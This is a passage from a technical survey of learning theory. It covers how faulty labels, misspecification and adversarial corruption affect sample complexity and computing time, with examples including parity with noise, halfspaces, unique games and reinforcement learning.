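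In this construction, A never receives a faulty label. It reduces a possibly infinite class to a finite list, and the raters' labels are used only to rank that list. The solution to the noisy problem therefore includes the solution to the noise-free one as a component, which is about the strongest support learning theory could give to research that starts from perfect labels.

The reduction can be very slow. Step 2 runs A on every labeling the class can produce, and a class of VC dimension 20 can label 2,000 messages in more than 10^47 ways. The learner can't skip any of these labelings because it can't identify in advance which one matches h*. Hopkins and colleagues point out that classes like halfspaces rule out a fast reduction of this generality unless P = NP.

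As a statement about data, though, the theorem holds in many settings. The reduction covers the Benedek–Itai example and, with modifications, learners that must withstand small changes to their inputs. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *A Characterization of Multioutput Learnability*, use the reduction for rules that give several outputs at once, such as all the tags that apply to an image. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that realizable and agnostic learnability are equivalent in its setting too.

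The three steps do not preserve *differential privacy*, the property that changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's output. In *Stability is Stable*, Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) therefore convert a private learner for perfect labels into a *replicable* one, which usually returns exactly the same output on a fresh sample if its internal coin tosses stay the same. They then make the replicable learner agnostic with the three steps and convert the result back into a private learner.

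### Labels that arrive one at a time

In *online learning*, the learner receives messages one at a time, with no separate training sample. It predicts each message's label, then sees the true verdict. An adversary may choose the messages and verdicts. With perfect labels, the aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the exact limit on mistakes, the *Littlestone dimension* of a class. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than this. For each message, it splits the surviving rules into those that would block it and those that would pass it, and predicts with the group that has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, it discards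 that group, and the dimension of the remaining rules is at least one lower. For a class of 2^20 rules, the limit is at most 20 mistakes. For the length cut-offs, it is infinite if lengths can be any real number, because an adversary can always pick a message whose length is between those of the longest message passed so far and the shortest one blocked. So a class that is easy to learn from a random sample can be impossible to learn online.

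One wrong label can make this algorithm permanently discard the best rule. When labels can be arbitrary, the goal is instead low *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best rule in hindsight. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 how to keep regret low, again by running the perfect-label learner on reliable labels. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) describes the method.

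Suppose the perfect-label learner A makes at most M mistakes, and there are T rounds. The method creates one "expert" for every possible set of at most M rounds. Each expert runs its own copy of A, reverses that copy's predictions on the rounds in its set, and feeds the resulting predictions back to the copy as the true labels, ignoring the raters' labels. One expert's set contains exactly the rounds on which A would disagree with the best rule h*. That expert's predictions match h* on every round, so its copy of A receives noise-free labels from h*.

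The learner doesn't know which expert this is, so it combines them all using Hedge, a standard method. Hedge gives each expert a weight and lowers it whenever the expert contradicts the raters. In each round, the learner follows one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. The learner's expected regret is of order √(MT ln T). If A is the Standard Optimal Algorithm, M is the Littlestone dimension, so a finite dimension is enough for learning from faulty labels as well as perfect ones.

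The guarantee is much weaker when the labels can be arbitrary. For an infinite class of Littlestone dimension 20, perfect labels guarantee at most 20 mistakes, however many messages arrive. With arbitrary labels and a million messages, the usual analysis of Hedge allows about 11,000 mistakes beyond those of the best rule. That is just over 1 per cent of the messages, and the share keeps falling as more arrive. As with random samples, the guarantee is better when some rule fits the labels almost perfectly. Attias and colleagues report that if the best rule makes k mistakes, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(kD) + D, where D is the Littlestone dimension.

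The number of experts in this example is about 4 × 10^101. Attias and colleagues reduce it by removing the experts that follow label sequences no rule in the class could produce, which is most of them. Their version builds the sequences round by round, queries an oracle to check whether any rule fits each one, and drops a sequence as soon as no rule fits. At round t, at most order t^d sequences remain, where d is the VC dimension, which is never larger than the Littlestone dimension and can be far smaller. The total number of oracle queries is of order T^(d+1). Earlier methods that accessed the class only through an oracle needed a number of queries whose exponent grew exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

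The improvement is huge, but the algorithm is still slow, since T^(d+1) is 10^16 with d = 3 and 10,000 messages. Attias and colleagues also prove that if a learner of this type asks Q questions, and Q grows more slowly than √T, its regret is at least of order T/Q, even for some classes of Littlestone dimension 1. A learner with a fixed number of questions therefore keeps making avoidable mistakes at a constant rate.

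The 2009 method assumes that A returns something sensible whatever labels it receives, since many of its experts feed A sequences that no rule in the class could produce. An algorithm designed for perfect labels may run forever on such sequences. This doesn't matter in ordinary learning theory, where a learner can be any mathematical function, but *Computable universal online learning* (2025) requires learners to be programs. In its setting, a class that is learnable from perfect labels may not be learnable agnostically, because agnostic learning requires that some program both learns the class from perfect labels and gives an answer on every inconsistent sequence.

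### Clean data that contain the answer

Other exceptions arise when clean data reveal the answer through a detail that the slightest error destroys. For example, raters might score each message's risk with a real number instead of labeling it acceptable or not, and every scoring rule in the class might encode its own serial number in the distant decimal places of each score. A single perfect score would then identify the rule. If the raters round their scores, the serial number is lost, and the class may be so rich that the learner can't find the rule in any other way.

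Hopkins and colleagues prove that such classes exist for nearly every reasonable way of measuring error on real-valued labels. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) uses a similar class, in which any two rules give different values on every item. This class can be learned from one clean example but cannot be learned agnostically. A slightly stronger starting assumption removes the exception. Hopkins and colleagues call a class *discretely learnable* if it remains learnable after its values are rounded to a finite set. For a broad range of error measures, they prove that this is equivalent to agnostic learnability, although for some measures the guarantee weakens from OPT + ε to a fixed multiple of OPT plus ε.

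Rounding doesn't help in the next example, which concerns a different task, *distribution learning*. The learner sees unlabeled random draws from an unknown source and has to estimate the probability of everything the source can produce. Its error is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the estimated and the true probability of any event. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) constructs a class of sources that is learnable from clean draws but not from corrupted ones.

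Each source in the class mixes three kinds of output. With probability 1 − 1/j, for some whole number j, it produces a blank. With probability 1/j³ it produces an *indicator*, a serial number that belongs to this source alone. Otherwise it picks at random from a finite list of numbers, which differs from source to source. At j = 10, that means 90 per cent blanks, 9.9 per cent entries from the list and 0.1 per cent indicators. (The construction allows other functions in place of j³, as long as they grow faster than j.)

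A learner with clean draws waits for the indicator and uses it to look up the exact source. If no indicator appears, it guesses that the source always produces blanks. That guess is off by 1/j, which is acceptable when j is at least 1/ε. For smaller j, the indicator is common enough to appear soon. The learner needs at most (1/ε)³ ln(1/δ) draws, or about 24,000 for ε = δ = 0.05.

Suppose an adversary removes the indicator. At j = 10 this removes a thousandth of the source's output, but the learner must then work out the list from its entries. Lists can be any length, so for any number of draws, some are too long to reconstruct. For some of these, the error stays above 1.2 per cent, twelve times the share removed. At j = 100 the error can be more than 1,000 times the share removed. No learner for this class can therefore keep its error within a fixed multiple of the corruption, as a robust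 learner should.

Adding false draws does much less harm than removing true ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a class is learnable from clean draws, it remains learnable when a share η of the draws comes from some other source. Their learner runs the clean-data learner on every large subset of the data, at least one of which contains no false draws, and then selects among the resulting estimates. The final estimate is within 2η + ε of the original source. The method is essentially the same as the three-step reduction, and just as slow.

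That result assumes the adversary fixes the false source before anyone draws the data. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) let the adversary see the draws first. The adversary can then defeat every learner on some classes that are learnable from clean data, just by adding draws. It adds the draws that a removing adversary would have deleted from a sample of a different source, so the learner can't tell which of the two sources the data came from.

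Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as "somewhat contrived", and the exception requires sources with an unlimited range of possible outputs. When the range is finite, earlier work by Blanc and others shows how to convert a method that withstands a fixed adversary into one that withstands an adaptive one, and the extra data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. These theorems are better read as a warning about method than as evidence that familiar distributions become unlearnable once the data contain errors. A learner that depends on a rare but decisive clue can look excellent on clean data and fail when the clue is missing.

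### Small errors that grow over many decisions

An agent in *reinforcement learning* influences what it sees, because each action it chooses affects its later situations and rewards, whereas a filter that classifies messages doesn't affect which messages arrive. For agents that influence what they see, a class that nearly contains the truth can be far worse than one that contains it exactly.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study an agent that describes each situation and action by d numerical features. A weighted sum of these features predicts the future reward of every action to within an error of ζ. Earlier work showed that if ζ is zero and the environment has no randomness, an agent can learn to act optimally from a moderate number of attempts. Du and colleagues prove that if ζ is about √(H/d), where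 H is the number of steps in an attempt, the agent may need a number of attempts exponential in H, even if it knows in advance where every action leads.

Their example is a tree of choices in which the agent turns left or right at every level and only one final position has a reward. With 30 levels there are more than 500 million final positions. The features are random directions in a space of many dimensions, where almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Weighting the features by the direction of the rewarded position gives a prediction close to 1 there and close to 0 everywhere else, so the misfit is small. But the agent can't find those weights without first finding the rewarded position, and the features don't indicate where it is.

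Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, found the exact trade-off in a simpler problem, where the agent makes a single choice among many actions. The agent can try about 4d ln ln d well-chosen actions and find one whose reward is within 2ζ(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 100 features and a misfit of ζ = 0.01, about 630 trials guarantee an action within about 0.3 of the best. That loss is about thirty times the misfit, but the number of trials doesn't depend on how many actions there are. Reducing the loss to near the misfit itself can require a number of trials that grows exponentially with d.

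This growth does not occur in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues point out that when test items come from the same distribution as the training items, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ζ², with no factor multiplying the misfit term. An agent, however, looks for the action with the highest predicted reward. This favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates, so low average error is not enough to protect the agent.

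In these examples the rewards are correct and only the class is at fault, but the analysis covers faulty rewards too. Lattimore and colleagues show that if each observed reward is wrong by up to β, the effect is the same as raising the misfit from ζ to ζ + β. Random errors are less harmful. Over n rounds of choosing among k actions, their algorithm loses at most about

√(dn ln k) + ζn√d · ln n

in total reward. Random noise accounts for the first term, whose share per round shrinks towards zero. The second term comes from the misfit and doesn't shrink, just as more labels from the same raters don't cure a systematic error.

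Researchers disagree about how often real agents face such cases. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the hard example relies on uninformative features, even though they technically allow accurate approximation. It adds that an agent can learn efficiently if the approximation is accurate enough. Du and colleagues reply in effect that their example is not rare, since almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. Both points are correct. But a trained network's features are not random, so the theorem is better evidence that a small misfit does not guarantee efficient learning than that learning will usually fail.

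Another approach, the agnostic guarantee for reinforcement learning, drops every assumption about rewards and asks only that the agent do nearly as well as the best *policy* (rule for choosing actions) in a given class. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known obstacle. In classification, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, since each label tests every rule. In reinforcement learning, however, one attempt may give no information about policies that would have acted differently. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed therefore grows with the number of policies rather than its logarithm, or exponentially with the number of steps.

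Some classes are easier to learn. Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of a class as the largest number of different situation-and-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step, in any environment without randomness. If the agent has a simulator that it can set to any situation, a class is learnable from a moderate amount of data exactly when its spanning capacity is moderate. If the agent must start each attempt from the beginning, a moderate spanning capacity is not enough.

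The proof of this last result uses an environment with a huge number of combination locks. The agent faces a randomly drawn lock, and only a correct sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward. An agent with a simulator can return to the same lock until it has worked out the combination, but an agent without one will almost never see the same lock twice. Jia and colleagues then identify an extra condition on the class that makes learning feasible again. In classification, the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable, both with perfect labels and with faulty ones. Jia and colleagues leave open which property determines learnability in agnostic reinforcement learning without a simulator.

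Expert demonstrations remove much of the difficulty. Du and colleagues note that in one of their exponentially hard problems, where the class contains the optimal policy, an agent needs only a moderate number of demonstrations from an expert. This is *imitation learning*, and language models do a version of it when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study learning from an expert when no model in the class matches the expert exactly. They measure the gap between the model's distribution over sequences and the expert's by squared *Hellinger distance*, which is zero when the two are identical. If the class contains the expert, standard next-token training on n sequences from a finite class of N models brings this gap below 2 ln(N/δ)/n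 with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on the sequence length H. If no model matches the expert and the best one has a gap of ζ², standard training may return a model with a gap of order Hζ². For sequences of 1,000 tokens, a best possible gap of 0.0001 can become a gap of about 0.1.

The growth comes from the training method, since the data contain enough information to avoid it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a different estimator keeps the gap within a constant multiple of the best possible at any length, but it requires an optimization too hard to be practical. They also make next-token training more robust, so that the gap grows by a factor of roughly H even where the standard version fails completely. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do substantially better than that factor.

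Faster alternatives are limited too. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can make the factor nearly independent of length for a simple family of models that choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. The same family is easy to learn when it contains the expert. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any constant K, but its computing time grows with K.

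## Theorems on computing time: easy problems that a few errors make hard

A learner can have more than enough labels and still have no practical way to find the rule that fits them best. The general reduction in the previous section turns any perfect-label learner into an agnostic one, but it has to run that learner on an astronomical number of labellings. Some problems are easy when every label is right, but nobody has found a method much faster than this reduction for when some labels are wrong. The fast methods for these problems only work if all the labels are consistent with one another.

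### Parity

Parity rules, which check whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones, are the clearest case. Take strings of three bits and the secret s = (1,1,0), which means that positions 1 and 2 count and position 3 doesn't. A learner that doesn't know s sees three labelled strings: 101 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these are equations:

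s₁ + s₃ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the equations for 101 and 011 gives s₁ + s₂ = 0, because s₃ cancels. The equation for 111 then gives s₃ = 0. Putting that into the other two equations gives s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1, so the learner has the secret.

Now suppose the label of 111 is wrongly 1. The same steps give s₃ = 1 and s₁ = s₂ = 0, so the learner concludes that the label is the third bit. That rule is wrong on four of the eight possible strings. The same happens with longer strings, because any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings. A learner that gets even one bit of the secret wrong therefore predicts no better than guessing.

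With perfect labels, Gaussian elimination solves such equations for strings of any length n in about mn² steps, where m is the number of labels (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026). For strings of 1,000 bits and slightly more than 1,000 labels, that is about a billion steps, which a laptop finishes in seconds. But if each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is less than one in 10^45.

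Elimination fails because it adds equations together, and every addition makes the result less reliable. The sum of two labels is right if both are right or both are wrong, which at η = 0.1 has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In general, the sum of k labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^k / 2.

At η = 0.1 and k = 20 this is about 50.6 per cent. A learner could still get the answer by majority vote, but would need thousands of independent sums of 20 labels each. On 1,000-bit strings, elimination typically adds hundreds of equations for each bit of the secret. At k = 500 the advantage over a coin toss is below 10^−48, which is too small for any feasible vote to detect.

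On uniformly random strings, the true rule contradicts about 10 per cent of the labels, while every other parity rule contradicts about half. Roughly 9,000 labels are therefore enough to distinguish the true rule from the rest of the 2^1000 candidates. But a learner that counts contradictions doesn't have time to check all the candidates.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, which they published in full in 2003. It starts with an enormous supply of labelled strings and keeps the sums short. Suppose it divides the 1,000 bits into five blocks of 200. It looks for pairs of strings that agree on one block and adds them, which cancels that block. After four rounds only one block is left, and each equation is the sum of just 16 labels, so it is right about 51.4 per cent of the time. The method then picks out equations that involve a single bit of the secret and takes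 a vote. Finding enough matching pairs requires more than 2^200 labels, which is far fewer than 2^1000 but still hopeless. With the best choice of block size, the running time is

2^{O(n/log n)}.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this problem, usually called *learning parity with noise* (LPN), and many researchers now build on the assumption that it is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once the strings are long enough. Even a small error rate seems to make the problem hard. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), Michael Alekhnovich built an encryption scheme on LPN with an error rate of about 1/√n, or 3 per cent when n is 1,000 bits.

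The main evidence for the assumption is that decades of attempts to refute it have failed. *Beyond LWE* describes a proof that links LPN to the hardest cases of another problem, but the proof applies only when the labels are almost pure noise, and the other problem is only mildly hard. Knowing that only k of the n positions in the secret count doesn't remove the difficulty. The learner can then try every set of k positions, which takes about n^k steps, but *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that with noisy labels no known algorithm makes the exponent grow more slowly than k.

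When the strings are uniformly random, adversarial label errors make parity little harder to learn than random errors do. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) cites a reduction that converts parity with adversarial label errors into parity with random errors, so the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman works for both. The large increase in difficulty comes from going from no errors to a few random ones.

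### Learning from averages

In Kearns's *statistical query* model, the learner sees only averages. It can choose any quantity that depends on an item and its label, and it receives the average of that quantity to within some tolerance τ. This excludes methods that rely on individual labels being right.

Random errors shift such averages in a predictable way, so the learner can correct them. Suppose 5 per cent of the marketplace's messages contain "wire the money" and 4 per cent contain it and are frauds. Raters who flip a random tenth of the labels will mark 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 per cent of messages as unacceptable messages with that phrase. A learner that knows η recovers the true figure:

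(3.7 − 0.1 × 5) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 4.

Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. If η is unknown, the learner can try a range of values and keep the rule that fits best.

Kearns proved that any class with an efficient statistical query learner, which uses only averages over the examples, also has an efficient learner for labels with random errors at any rate below one half. Most standard learning algorithms can be rewritten to use only averages, so their noise-free results carry over to random errors.

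Parity is the exception, and Kearns proved this without relying on any unproved assumption. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and the strings are uniformly random. A query can measure how strongly the labels correlate with some function g of the string. Different parity rules have zero correlation with one another, so at most 1/τ² rules can have a correlation with g above τ. For all the others, "zero" is an acceptable answer. At τ = 0.001, each query therefore excludes at most a million rules, and a learner facing 2^1000 rules would need about 2^980 queries.

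A learner can also tolerate random errors by means other than averaging. Suppose it knows that only the first k = log n · log log n positions of the string can affect the label. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method then takes 2^{O(k/log k)} steps, which is polynomial in n, while a statistical query learner needs a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial in n. This exception is artificial, though. The practical lesson of Kearns's theorem is that a method designed for perfect labels is likely to tolerate random errors if it relies on totals over many labels, but shouldn't be expected to if it chains exact deductions from one label to the next.

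The correction works only for random errors. If raters approve every fraudulent message that is courteous, the average they report for courteous messages is wrong, and no value of η corrects it.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace blocks a message if its weighted score w·x exceeds a threshold θ. An "unacceptable" label requires w·x > θ and an "acceptable" label requires w·x ≤ θ, so each label gives a linear inequality on the weights. *Linear programming* finds weights that satisfy any consistent set of these inequalities in polynomial time. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) lists several other fast methods for clean labels, including the Perceptron, which dates from the 1950s.

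Unlike parity, halfspaces can still be learned in polynomial time when the errors are random. Kou and Meka credit this result to work from 1996 and 1997. Later algorithms also handle Massart noise, in which the probability of error varies from item to item but stays below a limit.

If errors can be arbitrary, a single wrong label can make the inequalities inconsistent, and linear programming then shows only that no solution exists. The learner must choose which labels to ignore. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, there are more than 10^241 sets of 100 to choose from.

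For every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels, even if some halfspace agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. Feldman and colleagues proved this for numerical features, and Guruswami and Raghavendra proved it for yes-or-no features. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a scoring rule that contradicts fewer than 49 per cent of the labels, even if the marketplace's best rule contradicts only 1 per cent.

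Both theorems apply only to a learner that must return a halfspace. The proofs encode an NP-hard problem in the labelled items and decode its solution from the halfspace's weights. Other types of rule have no such weights. This is a large limitation, because the marketplace wants an accurate filter and doesn't need it to be a halfspace.

Closing the loophole took stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. In 2016 Amit Daniely assumed that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations is far from solvable. He showed that, under this assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below one half, whatever type of rule it returns, even if the best halfspace's error is an arbitrarily small constant. Stefan Tiegel reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the presumed hardness of lattice problems, on which many encryption schemes depend. Racca, Sanyal and Singhal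 (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, cite Tiegel's theorem as the reason to look for assumptions about the data.

### Halfspaces on well-behaved data

All these hardness results allow the items to follow any distribution, including one designed to be difficult. If the items follow a familiar distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction), fast learning is possible again even with arbitrary labels.

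The standard method, which Adam Kalai and colleagues published in 2008, doesn't look for a halfspace at all. It writes each label y as +1 or −1 and fits a polynomial p of limited degree that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|. This is an easy optimization, with no false minima. The method then classifies an item by whether p(x) exceeds some threshold between −1 and 1. The argument for it, which Racca and colleagues adapt to private learning, has three steps:

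1. A prediction of +1 for a label of −1 misses by 2, so the best halfspace has an average loss of 2·OPT.
2. If some polynomial is within α of that halfspace on average, its loss is at most 2·OPT + α, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well.
3. A threshold picked at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies an item with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. Some threshold therefore has error at most OPT + α/2.

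The argument holds whether or not the labels are consistent. But for Gaussian items the degree of the polynomial is about 1/α², so with d features the number of labels and the computing time grow as d^{O(1/α²)}. At α = 0.1 that exponent is around 100, ignoring constants, which makes the method far too slow to run even though its computing time is polynomial in d.

A much better exponent seems unlikely. Racca and colleagues note that statistical query methods provably need this much computing time. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* that, when the items are uniformly random strings of bits, even a modest improvement in the exponent would give a faster algorithm for parity with noise. That problem is also easy with perfect labels but hard with faulty ones.

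Learners can be much faster if an error of several times OPT is acceptable. With Gaussian items, known methods reach an error of C·OPT + α, for a fixed constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/α. Racca and colleagues achieve this privately with about d/α² labels. This guarantee is useful when OPT is small. If C were 5 and the best halfspace contradicted 1 per cent of the labels, the learner's filter would contradict about 5 per cent.

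For random strings of bits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. It tolerates an adversary who corrupts some of the items as well as their labels. But its error guarantee is very weak, at most of order OPT^{1/25} + ε. Leaving out constants, the bound is 83 per cent when OPT is 1 per cent, and it drops below one half only when OPT is less than about 3 in 100 million. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the 25 might be improved. For now, the result shows that polynomial time is possible in principle, but the bound is too weak to guarantee a usable filter.

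There is also a limit on how close to OPT itself a fast learner can get. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, base their proof on *learning with errors* (LWE), a relative of parity with noise. In LWE the arithmetic is modulo a larger number, and every equation is off by a small random amount. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of

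OPT + 1/(log d)^{1/2 + c}

for any c above zero, even with Gaussian items and a threshold fixed at zero. That margin shrinks so slowly that, leaving out constants, it is still around a quarter at a million features when c is small. An algorithm that cannot beat it gives a poor additive guarantee, although it may still achieve a multiple of OPT.

Kou and Meka instead compare their learner's accuracy with that of the best halfspace when each yes-or-no feature the halfspace receives is flipped at random with a small probability σ. Halfspaces whose classifications depend on tiny differences in score do badly under these flips, so the learner doesn't have to match them. If extreme items are rare enough, the computing time is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed σ and ε. The comparison seems fair for a fraud filter, because a scoring rule that fails whenever a fraudster changes a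 few words is of little use.

### Unique games

Suppose a company has thousands of clocks that each show a whole hour, and a list of reports such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". The task is to set the clocks so that as many reports as possible are true. Each report allows exactly one setting of B for every setting of A, and vice versa. A puzzle made of one-to-one constraints like these is a *unique game*.

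If some setting of the clocks makes every report true, that setting is easy to find. An algorithm can set one clock to any time, use the reports to set its neighbours, then set their neighbours, and so on. In other unique games the starting value may matter, but with k possible values each connected group needs at most k attempts. Errors undermine this method just as they undermine elimination. If a random 1 per cent of reports are wrong, a chain of 100 reports is free of errors only 37 per cent of the time. Two chains that lead to the same clock may then disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which report is wrong.

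In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no fast method can handle unique games in which a small share of the constraints can't be satisfied. OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof and a version for the proof checker Lean, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the exact statement. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a fast procedure converts any 3SAT formula, a standard kind of logical puzzle, into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the game's constraints; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a share δ.

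If ε = δ = 0.01, an algorithm that could always satisfy 2 per cent of the constraints in a game where 99 per cent are satisfiable would solve 3SAT, which is NP-hard. The number of values, k, has to be large for this to be true. A random assignment satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average, so the clocks would need at least 100 hours on their dials. All the difficulty of a unique game comes from the 1 per cent of constraints that may have to be violated, whereas 3SAT is hard even when a formula has a perfect solution.

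Some unique games remain easy even with errors. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2008 that a fast algorithm finds a good assignment when the network of constraints is well connected. The hardness theorem for unique games is about the worst networks, just as the hardness results for halfspaces are about the worst sources of items.

Errors can also limit what a fast algorithm achieves without making the problem hopeless. Suppose there are two groups, and each report states that two accounts belong to different ones. With perfect reports, the same step-by-step method finds the groups. With faulty reports, let OPT be the share of reports that the best division contradicts. If OPT is 1 per cent, an algorithm that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995 finds a division that contradicts at most about 6.4 per cent. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast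 algorithm for this problem can guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of OPT, however large the multiple. Goemans and Williamson's error is of order √OPT, which is consistent with that proof because √OPT becomes a larger multiple of OPT as OPT shrinks. According to Aaronson, the Unique Games theorem implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly better approximations than those from *semidefinite programming*, the technique behind this algorithm, are NP-hard.

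A *polynomial threshold function* of degree r scores an item on single features and on products of up to r features, so it can add points when a message both mentions a bank and contains a link. With perfect labels, learning one is no harder in principle than learning a halfspace. The learner treats each product as a new feature, which turns 1,000 features into about 500,000 at degree 2. It then runs a linear program.

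In 2011 Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu proved two theorems about learning these functions from faulty labels. The first assumed the Unique Games Conjecture and showed that, for any fixed degree, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a function of that degree that agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels, even if some such function agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. Since October 2026 this theorem has needed only P ≠ NP. The second, which never depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, showed that it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 function that agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the labels, even if an ordinary halfspace agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. Allowing a halfspace learner to return a degree-2 function therefore doesn't help in the worst case. Neither theorem covers learners that may return any rule. Hardness results for those learners still need the assumptions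 of Daniely or Tiegel.

### How secure the hardness assumptions are

The results in this section depend on different unproved assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a well-known assumption of this kind, the *exponential time hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis was that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^{cn} steps for some c above zero, but OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose exponent is of order n log log n/√log n. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that conclusions derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

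Many of the theorems that assume the exponential time hypothesis need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^{n^{1−ε}} steps for any fixed ε above zero. The paper shows that most of the usual lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents. The NP-hardness theorems for halfspaces and unique games don't use the exponential time hypothesis, and they hold as long as P ≠ NP.

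Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, attacks LWE too, solving some versions in time 2^{Θ(n/ln ln n)}. That is slower than the running times Huang and Juba need to exclude, so their theorem is unaffected. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice-based encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a new attack for quantum computers and the other three support the security of such encryption. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. That is reassuring for users of today's encryption, but it doesn't settle the assumptions behind the learning theorems, because those concern how computing time grows as problems get larger.

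The assumed hardness of LWE also implies that some learning problems are hard even when every label is correct. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) considers rules that depend on only a few of N yes-or-no features, when the learner doesn't know which ones. If LWE is hard enough, no polynomial-time learner can handle every such rule that uses about log N features, even with correct labels and the freedom to return any type of rule. The same holds for decision trees with at most N leaves. Faulty labels can't make these problems easier. The simplest known method for rules that depend on a few features is to try every possible set of relevant features, and for 10 features out of 1,000 there are more than 10^23 sets.

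## Theorems on who places the errors and who picks the questions

If a tenth of the marketplace's labels are wrong because raters sometimes press the wrong button, a learner with enough data can still get arbitrarily close to the true rule. If the same share is wrong because fraudsters have got into the labelling system and changed the labels that matter most to them, the learner may misjudge a fifth of all messages, however much data it has. The outcome also depends on whether the learner can choose which messages to have labelled, which reduces the number of labels it needs most when the labels are perfect.

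### Random flips

Random error does the least harm. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that at any error rate η below one half, a learner with enough labels can find a nearly correct rule by choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as for statistical queries, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels at η = 0.1 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4 as it would without errors.

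Their bound also grows as 1/ε², but Laird found that 1/ε is enough. Messages on which two rules agree can't help a learner choose between them. Where a rule differs from the true one, the labels side with the true rule 90 per cent of the time at η = 0.1, so a modest number of such messages settles the matter. For a class of N rules,

m = 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

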